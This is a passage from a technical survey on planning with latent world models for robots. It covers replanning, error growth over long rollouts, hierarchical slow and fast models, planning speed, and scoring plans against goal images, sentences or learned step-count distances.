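With any of these methods, the agent can search again before finishing its plan. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) executes all 25 planned steps before searching again, in trials of at most 50 steps. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) instead searches again after every control step, up to 100 times per episode.

Replanning corrects errors left by a single search, but it also makes them harder to see. Suppose that in the example with the goal at 3, real actions have only 80% of the effect that the model predicts. The plan (1.75, 1.25) then ends at 2.4 instead of 3. Replanning for the remaining 0.6 brings the agent to 2.88, and replanning once more brings it to about 2.98. A benchmark that accepts anything within 0.2 of the goal would record a success, even though the model overestimated the movement by a quarter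 in every search.

Tian and colleagues point out that most benchmarks report only how often an agent succeeds over a whole episode with replanning. When they executed the plan from a single search without replanning, DINO-WM's planner succeeded on 39% of problems in which the agent had to pass through a door in a wall. LeWorldModel's planner solved 64% of cube-moving problems with one search and 70% with replanning. Replanning helps only when the agent can still undo its errors. If the gripper has knocked the cube off the table, a new search starts from an accurate picture of the situation, but no good plan is left.

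### Errors over a long rollout

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so an early error affects everything after it. Suppose each application of the predictor adds an error of at most *ε* and multiplies any existing error by at most *L*. After *H* steps, the total error *e<sub>H</sub>* satisfies

$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

With *L* = 1, the bound is 5*ε* after five steps and 25*ε* after 25. With *L* = 1.2, it is 7.4*ε* after five steps and about 472*ε* after 25. With *L* = 0.8, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 5*ε*. A robot arm moving through empty space is close to *L* = 1. Making contact with an object is more like *L* = 1.2 or higher, since a gripper that is a few millimetres off may miss the handle.

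Good one-step accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a long rollout will be accurate, but some long rollouts are. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) measured the prediction error of a reproduction of LeWorldModel in a simple two-room environment and divided it by the error of assuming that nothing moves. The ratio was 6.6% at 5 steps, 9.0% at 25, 15.2% at 50 and 18.9% at 75. This is only one model in one easy environment, and the ratio somewhat understates the growth in the model's error if the error of assuming that nothing moves also grows with time. Even so, the planner looked only 25 steps ahead, where the predictions were still good. It reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and Singh attributes the drop to the distance used as the cost function.

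Alrasheed and colleagues tested how far ahead latent models can guide a choice of action. They used five pretrained encoders and simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. At points along successful demonstrations, they compared the expert's next actions with 100 random alternatives, using the model to predict which would bring the arm closest to a later frame of the same demonstration. They call the guidance reliable as long as the expert's actions beat at least 90% of the alternatives on average.

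With rollouts of five control steps, guidance was reliable for targets five to ten steps away, depending on the encoder, while the tasks take 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend this range. Training it on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended the range from five to ten steps with the best-performing encoder, and longer training rollouts brought no further gain. However, when the planner's rollout reached the target, guidance stayed reliable for at least 20 steps.

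Even when the planner used the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, with five-step rollouts, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. The learned model achieved 40% at twenty steps. So the main problem at that distance was judging a five-step rollout by how close it came to a much more distant target, since good and bad plans look about equally close. Experiments on whole tasks also suggest this.

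| Target and length of rollout | Without replanning | With replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal, 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| Final goal, 30 steps | 36% | 52% |
| Sub-goals 5 steps apart, 5 steps | not reported | 76% |

The 30-step searches used six times as much rollout computation as the five-step search, but a 30-step search with the same computation as the five-step search still succeeded in 47% of episodes with replanning. The sub-goals came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a planner would not normally have.

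*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in a maze. LeWorldModel reached 50% of goals 50 steps away but only 13% of goals 200 steps away, and doubling the length of the rollout did not help. The doubled rollout covered about 50 steps and still ended far short of the goal, so this need not contradict the Meta-World result.

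They then looked for sub-goals in the model's own training data. Their planner links recorded frames that follow one another or look nearly alike. It finds the shortest route through these links to the goal, then searches for actions that reach a frame a few links ahead. Success at 200 steps rose to 85% without retraining. In the block-pushing task Push-T, the route also had to follow recorded pushes, because jumping between similar-looking frames could move the block without anything touching it. The method depends on recordings that cover a route to the goal.

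### Slow models and fast models

A planner can also generate its own sub-goals with a second world model that takes longer steps. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) outlined this idea. Precise prediction works only over short times and needs a lot of detail, so one network should make detailed short-term predictions and another should make coarser predictions over longer times.

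HWM, the system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, trains a fast model and a slow model on the same latent states. The fast model predicts one ordinary step ahead. The slow model predicts from one waypoint to another, several steps later. Its input action is a macro-action, a short code that a learned encoder computes from all the ordinary actions between the two waypoints. On a robot arm, a macro-action is four numbers, whereas 16 ordinary actions contain 112.

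HWM first runs CEM over macro-actions to find a sequence that the slow model predicts will end at the goal. The first waypoint in that sequence becomes the sub-goal, and a second CEM search uses the fast model to find ordinary actions that reach it. On the robot, each search covers only two of its own steps, and both run again after every movement. The slow search stays within the range of macro-actions the encoder produced during training, to avoid codes that correspond to no real movement.

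The slow model shortens the chain of predictions because it can predict two seconds ahead in one step, while the fast model takes up to 16. The fast model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the slow model beyond a second and a half. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compares one-level and two-level planning on several existing world models.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
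|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm: pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Unfamiliar mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

The one-level planner on the robot is V-JEPA 2-AC, run without the intermediate pictures used in its original tests. Given only the final picture, it never placed the cup or the box, because the arm must first move away from its final position to fetch the object, and a short search scores each such movement as a loss. With hand-made sub-goals, it succeeded in 80% of trials for both objects. Its predictions were therefore good enough, and the slow model replaced most of the person's work of making sub-goals.

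The macro-actions matter more to the gains than model size. On Push-T, a one-level model with slightly more parameters than the whole two-level system did worse than a smaller one-level model, so size alone does not explain the gains. In the hardest mazes, success fell from 83% to 37% when the slow search used strings of ordinary actions instead of macro-actions. On the robot, macro-action codes shorter than four numbers often gave no valid plan, while longer ones led to sub-goals that the fast planner could not reach.

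H-JEPA gives each level its own latent space. Each higher level takes every second state from the level below, and all levels train together, so a level tends to drop whatever it cannot predict over its own time span. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the upper levels kept the robot's position and lost the pose of its legs. The fast planner converts its predictions into the latent space above to check whether they match the sub-goal, so it can choose any leg movements that reach it.

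In this maze, planning with one level succeeded in 18% of trials, two levels in 39%, three in 73% and four in 63%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a one-level search that used the upper latent spaces only to measure distance. With this search, the three-level model reached at most 22%, so a better distance measure without sub-goals explains little of the gain. Sub-goals in a single shared latent space, as in HWM, reached only a little over half the three-level success rate, so the full gain required both sub-goals and the upper latent spaces.

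Adding levels did not always help. A three-level model did badly on Push-T, probably because the recordings are short and it could use only 58% as many transitions per pass through the data. On real robot videos, training at first failed completely because the encoder kept the easily predicted background and dropped the arm. An extra training term fixed this by requiring the action between two latent states to be predictable from them. These video tests compared planned movements with an expert's but did not run a robot, so *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* provides the stronger evidence that sub-goals work on a physical machine. However, a bad sub-goal from the slow model will still send the fast planner to the wrong place.

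### Planning time

Search time matters because the agent has to wait for the search to finish before acting. Wang and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2-AC chose each action about 15 times faster than the video model Cosmos. It also considered ten times as many candidate plans, so it was about 150 times faster per plan. A video model must generate every image in every rollout, including irrelevant background details, while a latent model only updates the numbers it uses for scoring.

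Latent models also differ greatly in planning speed. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) report in *LeWorldModel* that their model plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Neither model generates images, but LeWorldModel represents each frame with about 200 times fewer tokens, the units a predictor processes. Planning at two levels can also save time. HWM matched or beat one-level planners with up to three times less computation.

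The other way to reduce computation is to score fewer candidate plans. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a model to propose actions as well as predict their results, so the planner scores only a few plausible plans. It reports planning 32.3 times faster than with CEM. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) adds a learned proposer to H-JEPA models without retraining them, and keeps its proposals close to demonstrated behaviour so that they are less likely to exploit the model's errors.

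Alrasheed and colleagues combined their world model with an existing policy that turns images and a written instruction into robot actions. At each step, the policy proposed eight action sequences, and they used the world model to select the one whose predicted outcome was closest to a nearby sub-goal. The success rate on 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. With new objects or unfamiliar movements, the success rate stayed near zero with or without the world model, because the policy rarely proposed a sequence worth choosing. A CEM search could have tried sequences the policy didn't propose, but it would have had to score hundreds of plans for every step.

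## Scoring plans against a goal image or a sentence

The easiest way to score a plan is to use the representation that the world model already computes. If the goal is in the same form as a predicted future, the planner can measure how well the two match, with no need to collect rewards or train a reward model. The goal can be a photograph of the finished scene or, with a suitable encoder, a sentence.

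### A photograph as the goal

For a goal photograph *o<sub>g</sub>*, the usual cost is the square of the latent distance that most of the planners above minimise:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - f(o_g) \rVert^2 .$$

Only the goal photograph changes from task to task, so the same encoder and predictor can work for any goal someone can photograph, provided their training data cover the movements needed to reach it.

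In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this with an encoder that had not been trained on the tasks. They froze DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and trained only a predictor of about 19 million parameters. DINOv2 divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers, so one latent state contains about 75,000 numbers. The planner searches with CEM and replans during execution.

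| Task | Training data | DINO-WM | DINOv2 with one vector per image | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a ball through a maze | 2,000 random trajectories | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Pass through a door in a wall | 1,920 random trajectories | 96% | 58% | 100% |
| Bring a two-joint arm into a given pose | 3,000 trajectories | 92% | 60% | 64% |
| Push-T | 18,500 noisy replays of expert demonstrations | 90% | 44% | 30% |

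Each figure covers 50 pairs of starts and goals. DINOv2 can also summarise a whole image in one vector, and planning with that summary worked in the maze but failed much more often on the other three tasks. Zhou and colleagues think the summary loses the spatial detail that the harder tasks require. Two other pretrained encoders that produce a single vector did even worse on those three tasks. In two further tasks, a robot arm had to rearrange a rope or a pile of about a hundred particles, and DINO-WM came closer to the photographed arrangement than the other models.

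The comparison with DreamerV3 is less fair than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues trained every model without the rewards that DreamerV3 normally learns from. TD-MPC2, which also relies on rewards to shape its latent states, never reached a goal in the four tasks above.

The search method also mattered. On Push-T, a single CEM search without replanning succeeded in 86% of trials, while gradient descent on the same objective succeeded in 28%.

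Specifying a new goal takes only one photograph, but the planner can still fail when an object is unfamiliar or the model has too little training data. When Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM on many room layouts and then moved the wall and door to unfamiliar places, it succeeded in 82% of trials. After training on four block shapes, it succeeded with unfamiliar shapes in only 34%. On ordinary Push-T, its success rate rose from 8% with 200 training trajectories to 48% with 1,000 and 92% with all 18,500.

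### Learning the encoder as well

LeWorldModel, or LeWM, learns its encoder and predictor together from recordings of the environment where it will plan. It has about 15 million parameters and a latent state of 192 numbers, and training takes a few hours on one GPU. Maes and colleagues compared it with DINO-WM and with PLDM, an earlier model that also learns both parts together but has to balance seven loss terms, while LeWM has two. They used 20,000 recorded episodes for Push-T and 10,000 for each of the other three environments.

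On Push-T, LeWM's success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's. LeWM also beat DINO-WM on Push-T and at reaching with a two-joint arm. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm, possibly because a three-dimensional scene is harder to learn from scratch. Both older models beat LeWM in Two-Room, where a dot has to move from one room to another through a door, even though this is the simplest of the four environments.

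In these tests, each goal photograph came from the same recording as the starting position, typically 25 steps later, so every goal was reachable and the camera and lighting matched. Someone giving a robot a new task would have to produce such a photograph before the robot had done the task.

A small latent state can also lose part of the goal. Maes and colleagues trained separate networks to estimate physical quantities from the latent states. In the cube environment, the networks estimated the gripper's position from LeWM's latent state almost perfectly, but their estimates of its rotation had a correlation of only 0.21 with the true rotation, compared with 0.92 with DINOv2's features. If the goal photograph shows the gripper turned by 90 degrees, a plan that turns it will score hardly any better under LeWM than one that doesn't.

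The weak result in Two-Room needs a different explanation, because a linear readout recovers the dot's position from LeWM's latent state as accurately as from PLDM's. Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, attribute it to the squared distance used to score plans. LeWM's training pushes its latent states towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in all 192 directions, although two numbers are enough to locate a dot. Noise fills many of the other directions, and the squared distance counts this noise as heavily as the position.

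To fix this, Jang and Ryoo model each step as *z′* = *Az* plus noise, where *A* is a matrix fitted to recorded latent states. The variance in every direction must stay at 1, so if a direction keeps a fraction *a* of its value from one step to the next, its noise must have variance 1 − *a*<sup>2</sup>. For *a* = 0.95 the noise variance is about 0.10, and for *a* = 0.2 it is 0.96. They measure the distance to the goal only in the directions with the least noise.

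This raised success in Two-Room and two mazes without any change to the encoder, predictor or search method. The largest gain, 54.7 percentage points, came when the planner looked ten predictor steps ahead instead of five. However, Push-T needed all 192 directions, and on the arm and cube tasks the chosen directions did no better than random ones. Noise in the distance therefore seems to explain much of the difficulty in simple navigation, but not in tasks where the agent has to move an object.

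### Details that the photograph fixes

Even without noise, a goal photograph includes details the person doesn't care about. Suppose the latent state of the living room consists of three numbers: the temperature in degrees, the lamp (0 when off, 5 when on) and the daylight. A tenant who wants a warm room supplies a photograph taken at noon, when the room was at 20 degrees and the lamp was on. It is now evening, the room is at 16 degrees, and the wiring cannot power the heater and the lamp at the same time. Let *d* be the difference in daylight between the photograph and the end of the plan.

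| Plan | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Heat for two hours | 20 degrees, lamp off | 0² + 5² + *d*² = 25 + *d*² |
| Heat for one hour, then switch on the lamp | 17 degrees, lamp on | 3² + 0² + *d*² = 9 + *d*² |

The planner chooses the colder room. The daylight doesn't affect this choice because no plan can change it, so it adds the same amount to both costs. (In a real encoder the numbers don't separate so neatly, so a change in lighting may affect the ranking.) The lamp distorts the choice because the agent controls it. The tenant never said that the lamp mattered more than a three-degree difference; that weighting comes from the scale of the latent numbers, which nobody chose.

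In robot tasks, the arm is often an irrelevant detail in the goal image. Terver and colleagues studied the design choices behind goal-image planners in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2026) and released a planner called JEPA-WM. Sakib and colleagues examined its cost function on nine simulated tasks in which an arm has to move an object. They varied the positions of the arm and the object independently to measure how much each contributed to the total. Moving only the hand by 5 centimetres added 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object out of place, at the edge of what counts as success.

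Sakib and colleagues then let the planner use the exact simulator instead of a learned predictor, and it still solved none of 72 episodes. The encoder's features contained the object's location, since a linear readout could recover it, but the cost favoured plans that put the arm in the pose shown in the goal image. The same bias appeared with other encoders, and even when they compared raw pixels.

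The same cost solved 65 of the 72 episodes when the goal was a frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration instead of the final photograph. To match the arm's pose in a nearby frame, the planner had to repeat roughly what the demonstrator did, which moved the object too. LeWM shows a similar failure on Push-T with goals 150 steps away. It succeeds in only 5% of trials and often moves the pusher to its position in the goal image while leaving the block behind.

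Benchmarks can hide this problem. In the version of Push-T that Zhou and colleagues used, a trial succeeds only if the pusher also ends at its position in the goal image. Both the distance and the benchmark therefore count the pusher's position, although somebody who only wants the block moved would not care about it.

### A sentence as the goal

A sentence can leave open details that a goal image would specify, and a person can write it before the robot has done anything. But most world models predict purely visual latent states, which have no defined distance from a sentence. Some systems learn the connection, but one of them, LAGO, needs thousands of demonstrations with written labels for each environment, according to Li and colleagues.

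The Grounded World Model instead predicts in a representation that is already connected to language. It starts from an existing embedding model, which other researchers trained to find videos that match a written query. The embedding model's vision encoder *E* turns a video clip into a set of latent vectors, and its readout *B* condenses either those vectors or a text into a single vector of length 1. If a sentence describes a clip well, their vectors point in similar directions.

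Li and colleagues freeze both parts and train a predictor *P* to work between them. To score a candidate movement *a*, software *R* first draws the robot, and only the robot, at five moments of the movement against a black background. The current camera image *o* and these five drawings form a six-frame clip, which *E* encodes. The predictor turns the result into the latent vectors of the clip that would really follow, including what happens to the objects. The readout condenses this prediction, and the planner compares it with the vector for the instruction *ℓ*:

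$$C(a) = -\big\langle\, B\big(P(E(o, R(a)))\big),\; B(\ell, E(o)) \,\big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Since both vectors have length 1, the sum is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The minus sign turns this similarity into a cost.

The predictor is trained on videos with the robot's movements and no sentences, so its only link to language is the frozen embedding model. As with a goal photograph, the same predictor works for every task, and a new instruction changes only the second vector.

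### The WISER test

Li and colleagues built a simulated benchmark called WISER to test whether this score picks out what an instruction refers to. Each scene has four coloured cubes and three printed pictures on a table. An instruction names a cube and the picture to put it on, often indirectly, for example as the picture that shows the result of 4 times 7. WISER has 288 training tasks and 288 test tasks. The test tasks have new pictures, descriptions and cube colours, but need only the same twelve robot motions as the training tasks.

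Every 20 control steps, the planner retrieves twelve demonstrated motions that fit the arm's current position, scores them and starts the best one. It completed 87% of the test tasks. For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten vision-language-action models on the same 1,728 demonstrations. These models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, averaged 90% on the training tasks but only 22% on the test tasks, where the best reached 47%. They still picked things up and put them down cleanly but chose the wrong cube or picture.

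Li and colleagues also changed one part of the planner at a time.

| What the planner scored | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| True future clips instead of predictions | 93% |
| Predicted latent vectors (the standard method) | 87% |
| The same, built on a different embedding model | 76% |
| A direct prediction of the single condensed vector | 61% |
| Predictions from actions given as numbers instead of drawings | 24% |
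| Clips from a video-generation model | 17% |
| The drawings of the robot, with no prediction | 9% |

The results with true futures show that the score works well here, since only the score can then cause a wrong choice of motion. The predictor's errors lower success by another six points. Without a prediction, success is about the same as choosing at random among twelve motions, because the drawings show the arm but not its effect on the cubes. The generated videos looked plausible but didn't follow the commanded movements.

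The score depends heavily on the embedding model. Even with true futures, a smaller version of the same model reached only 33%, and another video encoder, trained to match images with captions, reached 0%. Anyone using this kind of score therefore has to check it first on real robot clips, even if the embedding model is known for matching videos with text.

The twelve retrieved motions made the test much easier than open-ended planning. A demonstrator had already carried out each one competently, so the score was only needed to pick the one that fitted the instruction, not to reject grasps that would slip. The vision-language-action models had a harder job because they had to generate their movements, which the planner did not, although most of their failures came from choosing the wrong object. WISER also did not test what happens when a search can find plans whose predicted results are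 wrong.

The planner also relied on hand-written rules that split each instruction into a picking part and a placing part, and it switched from one to the other on a signal from the gripper. When it used the whole instruction as its goal throughout, its success rate fell from 87% to 73%. For the best vision-language-action model, the fairer figure to compare is its 47% with whole instructions, because it did worse with split ones.

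### From twelve motions to a real robot

Li and colleagues then trained a new predictor on about 75,000 episodes from Droid and 35,000 simulated ones, and ran a small test in which the planner had to search. Three cubes stood around the robot's closed fingers, and the instruction was to push the cube of a given colour. CEM searched for the endpoint of a straight slide across the table, so each plan consisted of just two numbers. In 300 runs, the robot moved the named cube at least 3 centimetres 153 times and never moved another cube. Using the score, the planner reliably chose the right cube, but only about half of the movements it selected made good contact.

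Their larger tests again restricted the candidates. On a simulated table with a banana, a puzzle cube, a bowl and two bins, geometric software proposed 16 collision-free movements without using the instruction. The score determined which object to grasp, and a separate network determined how to grasp it. The system succeeded in all 70 trials across 14 instructions, including one for the object that was neither a toy nor a container.

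V-JEPA 2-AC chose from the same movements with a goal photograph in place of the sentence and succeeded in 25 trials. It completed every trial in which the target was the bowl or the green bin and failed every other one, as it would if it chose those two targets whatever the photograph showed. The test put V-JEPA 2-AC at a disadvantage because it had to score complete movements, whereas in its original tests it replanned after each short one. The results still suggest that a good photograph is not enough if the distance is insensitive to the object that matters.

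The perfect score for the sentence also depended on the camera, which Li and colleagues chose after looking at two views. When the camera was on the opposite side, the system failed all five trials with "the yellow object", because the banana looked small and lay in shadow. Averaging the scores from both cameras corrected the mistake.

On a real Franka arm, the Grounded World Model completed 55 of 60 trials. The trials used twelve instructions, half for picking something up and half for putting it down, and some described objects indirectly, such as a container made of paper. TiPToP, a planner that uses a large commercial vision-language model to identify objects, completed 52 trials. These results don't show that the Grounded World Model understands instructions better, because it chose a wrong object twice while TiPToP never did, and five of TiPToP's eight failures came from one open box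 for which its geometric software found no placement. The Grounded World Model's clearer advantage is that it runs on a single local graphics card and scores 16 candidates in about 2.5 seconds, while TiPToP's calls to a remote model typically took 6 seconds.

### Asking a language model about the future

Instead of comparing two vectors, a planner can ask a vision-language model questions about each predicted future and use the probability of "yes" as the score. With several questions *q<sub>i</sub>* and weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, the score of a plan is

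$$S = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{yes} \mid q_i, \text{predicted future}).$$

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf next to a vase. For a fast plan, the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the cup ends up on the shelf and 0.3 that the vase is still standing. For a slow plan, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.95. If the planner scores the plans only on the question about the cup, it chooses the fast plan. If it adds the probabilities for both questions with equal weights, it chooses the slow plan, which scores 1.75 against 1.2 for the fast one. Questions can therefore cover side effects that a short instruction leaves out, but somebody has to think of the questions and set their weights.

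Li and colleagues name several similar systems. VLMPC queries a vision-language model about generated video, and *Semantic World Models* (2025) makes its predictions as answers to questions. FOREWARN uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to describe the predicted futures in words and rank them. Li and colleagues did not compare their own score with any of these systems.

In 81% of the WISER test tasks, a small vision-language model correctly identified which of the scene's three pictures matched the description. The best vision-language-action model, built from the same small model, reached the right picture in only 51%. The Grounded World Model reached it in 88%, but it uses a larger embedding model, and the small model was asked about the current image, not a predicted one. The 81% result shows only that a language model can answer the kind of question such a score needs.

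Speed limits this method more than the others. If a model took a tenth of a second to score each plan, a CEM search over 9,000 plans would take 15 minutes. Asking questions is more practical when another system has already narrowed the choice to a few plans.

Agents that work in text can use one language model as both predictor and judge. Before booking a ticket, an agent can prompt the model to predict the result and then to judge whether that result meets the user's request. This needs no extra training, and the goal can be anything the user can write down. But the prediction and the judgment are likely to contain the same mistakes. If the model wrongly treats the cheapest fare as changeable, it will predict a flexible ticket and then approve the purchase because the ticket is flexible. A different model might judge the purchase correctly, but only if the prediction includes the type of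 fare.

### What a person supplies and what the score leaves out

| Goal | What a person supplies | What the score cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | A picture of the finished scene, and often more pictures for the stages of a long task | That a visible detail doesn't matter; anything outside the picture |
| Sentence, compared as a vector | The sentence, a suitable embedding model, a calibrated camera and, in most of the tests above, a source of sensible movements | Distinctions that the embedding model doesn't register; whether the best candidate is good enough |
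| Questions about a predicted future | The questions, their weights and a model to answer them | Anything nobody asks about, or that the prediction leaves out |
| Language model as predictor and judge | A written task and a description of the situation | Consequences the model doesn't know about |

The Grounded World Model (second row) ranks its candidate movements but has no threshold for rejecting them all. This is risky in practice because the planner executes the movement with the highest similarity even if none of them carries out the instruction.

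A single photograph also cannot specify a speed. Zhou and colleagues found that the predictor itself needed several images to capture motion. Success on Push-T rose from 76% with one past frame to 92% with three. A goal such as "keep the ball rolling slowly" would need a short clip or a separate term in the cost.

The distance to a goal image depends only on the last predicted state. A plan that swings a knife past somebody's face and puts it down in the right place gets the same score as one that slides it slowly along the table. The image gives some accidental protection against lasting damage. If it shows an intact vase, a plan that breaks the vase ends further from the goal, provided the encoder retains information about the vase.

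A sentence gives less protection of this kind, since "put the cup on the shelf" is still a good description of a video in which the vase falls over. The Grounded World Model scores six frames spread over about three seconds, not just the last one, so an accident along the way could lower a plan's score, but only by making the clip a worse match for the sentence.

A designer can add a cost for the whole path:

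$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - f(o_g) \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{k=1}^{H} h(\hat z_k),$$

where *h* measures the harm in each predicted state and *β* sets its weight. For the knife, *h* could rise as the blade comes closer to a person. Somebody has to define it, and the latent state has to contain the positions of both the blade and the person. LeWM's predictor also advances five control steps at a time, so *h* would miss a knife that came close and moved away again between two predicted states.

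## Learning a score that measures progress

Suppose an agent at (4, 0) on a grid has to reach (6, 0). A wall runs along *x* = 5, and its only door is at (5, 10). The goal is 2 units away in a straight line, but the walk takes 22 steps: ten up, two across and ten down.

A planner that scores plans by straight-line distance to the goal and looks five steps ahead will leave the agent where it is. Five steps towards the door would bring the agent to (4, 5) and cut the remaining walk to 17 steps, but would raise the straight-line distance from 2 to about 5.4. Replanning doesn't help, because the next search starts from the same place and gets the same result. The planner would have to look 21 steps ahead to find a plan that ends closer to the goal than the agent already is.

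Even with a perfect model of the grid, a planner that scores states by straight-line distance to the goal will get stuck behind the wall. If the score were the number of steps left to walk, looking one step ahead would be enough, since the first step up lowers the count from 22 to 21. Latent distances between images often behave like straight-line distance, because an image of the agent just across the wall from the goal looks much like an image of the agent at the goal.

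### Why prediction leaves distances unreliable

The prediction objective compares each predicted latent state with the one that actually follows, so it mainly constrains neighbouring moments. The extra term that prevents collapse constrains how widely the latent states spread overall. Neither term compares a state with a goal twenty steps later. Hu (2026) therefore argues in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* that preventing collapse does not make the distances between latent states meaningful.

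One of Hu's tests uses a simulated cup that slides when pushed lightly and usually tips over for good when pushed hard. Hu trained the same small encoder and predictor with each of three common safeguards against collapse, including the one in LeWM. With all three, tipped and upright cups were mixed together in the latent space. A planner that looked three steps ahead did well when the goal was three steps away, but when it was forty steps away, the planner failed in 38–52% of trials, mostly by tipping the cup. On a grid with a cliff, it failed in 41–76% of trials with the most distant goals.

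Hu then replaced the learned predictor with the true physics. With LeWM's encoder, the planner still failed in 54% of the cup trials and 42% of the cliff trials, so these failures came from the distance, not the predictions. The environments are tiny, with images 32 pixels wide, and the data comes from random actions, but the substitution cleanly separates the two causes.

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, explain why the distance loses its value far from the goal. Take a state *x* and a goal *y* that comes *k* steps later in the same recording. The average squared distance between them is

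$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = B(k) - 2q(k),$$

where *B* depends on the average position and spread of each set of states, and *q* measures how strongly the paired states vary together. Suppose the latent state is one number with variance 1, and its correlation with its own value *k* steps later is 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>. The average squared distance is then 2(1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>). It rises from 0.20 at one step to 0.38 at two, but only from 1.76 at twenty steps to 1.78 at twenty-one. In 50 recorded runs in each of two navigation environments, Yu and Ye found the same pattern: *B* hardly changed with *k*, and the changes in *q* shrank as *k* grew.

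Sakib and colleagues measured how often the latent distance correctly picks the better of two neighbouring states. In their navigation environments, it was almost always correct next to the goal, but only 50–59% of the time six links away in their graph of recorded frames, where chance is 50%. Accuracy fell just as quickly with raw pixels as with V-JEPA 2 features. Hu's explanation is therefore incomplete, because raw pixels aren't shaped by any safeguard against collapse. Comparing two whole images seems to be a poor guide over long distances with any encoder.

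Irrelevant detail makes squared distance an even worse measure of progress, because the distance adds up differences in every latent number. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a direction's average contribution to the squared distance between two random states is twice its variance. Suppose ten numbers with variance 1 describe the lighting and background, and an eleventh with variance 0.01 gives a cube's position. A decoder can recover the position exactly by multiplying the eleventh number by ten, but the position contributes only 0.02 to an average squared distance of 20.02, or 0.1%.

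Across random pairs of images, LeWM's latent distances correlated poorly with true differences in the variables that matter for each task. The rank correlation was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on moving a cube, compared with 0.70 and 0.46 for DINO-WM. LeWM still solved more trials of both tasks than DINO-WM, so a poor correlation across random pairs doesn't rule out good planning near the goal.

Latent distance can also fail to reflect the position of the one object that the agent controls. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues trained LeWM on scenes with one ball that moves by itself and one that moves only when the agent pushes it (*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, 2026). Latent distance correlated at 0.40 with the free ball's position and at −0.0008 with the controlled ball's. They conclude that the encoder omits the controlled ball's position. The correlation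 alone doesn't prove this, since a decoder might still recover the position, but the distance gives a planner no useful signal for moving the ball.

### Counting the remaining steps

Let *D*(*s*, *g*) be the expected number of steps from state *s* to goal *g* for an agent that acts as well as possible. It is 0 at the goal, and everywhere else

$$D(s,g) = 1 + \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[D(s',g)\big],$$

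where *s′* is the state after action *a*. The agent spends one step and then has the expected remainder of the best available next state. At (4, 0), a step up leaves 21 steps, walking into the wall leaves 22, and a step left leaves 23. The minimum is 21, so *D* is 22. If every step failed one time in five and left the agent in place, the expected walk would be 22/0.8 = 27.5 steps.

If every route carries some risk of never arriving, the expected arrival time is infinite for all of them and can't be used to rank them. Many methods therefore use the expected value of *γ*<sup>*T*</sup>, where *T* is the arrival time and *γ* is a discount slightly below 1. Never arriving counts as 0. With *γ* = 0.95, the expected value is 0.32 at the start and 0.42 after five steps towards the door.

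The number of steps also depends on the direction. In the living room from the first section, heating from 14 to 20 degrees takes three hours, while cooling back to 14 takes six. One push can tip a cup over, but more pushes won't set it upright. A quasimetric is a distance that can differ in the two directions but still obeys the triangle inequality, so going through a third state is never shorter than the best direct route. Euclidean distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a one-way change.

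Hu's method, Sense, builds direction into the distance:

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(0,\; y_i - x_i).$$

If an upright cup has the latent state (3, 1) and a tipped one (1, 1), the distance from upright to tipped is 0 and the distance back is 2. In training, the encoder receives a state and a batch of candidates, and must assign the shortest distance to the candidate that came later in the same recording. No tipped cup stands up again in the recordings, so training increases the distance from tipped to upright without anyone labelling the tipping as a failure. The planner uses the sum of the distance to the goal and the distance back. At the most distant goals, failures fell to 0% with the cup, 1% at the cliff and 4% in a box-pushing puzzle. A pendulum task still failed 33% of the time.

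Making the score directional explains only part of this improvement. Hu also trained a symmetric version on the same data with the same kind of loss. With that version, the agent tipped the cup in 33% of trials, but it fell off the cliff in only 7% and made an irreversible mistake in the puzzle in 1%. With either version, about a fifth of pendulum trials ended in a fall. Learning which states follow which therefore seems to account for most of the gain outside the cup task. Sense's distance reflects how much more often a state follows another than it occurs in the data overall, so it is not a step count either, and it depends on how the agent behaved when the data were collected.

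### Learning step counts from recordings

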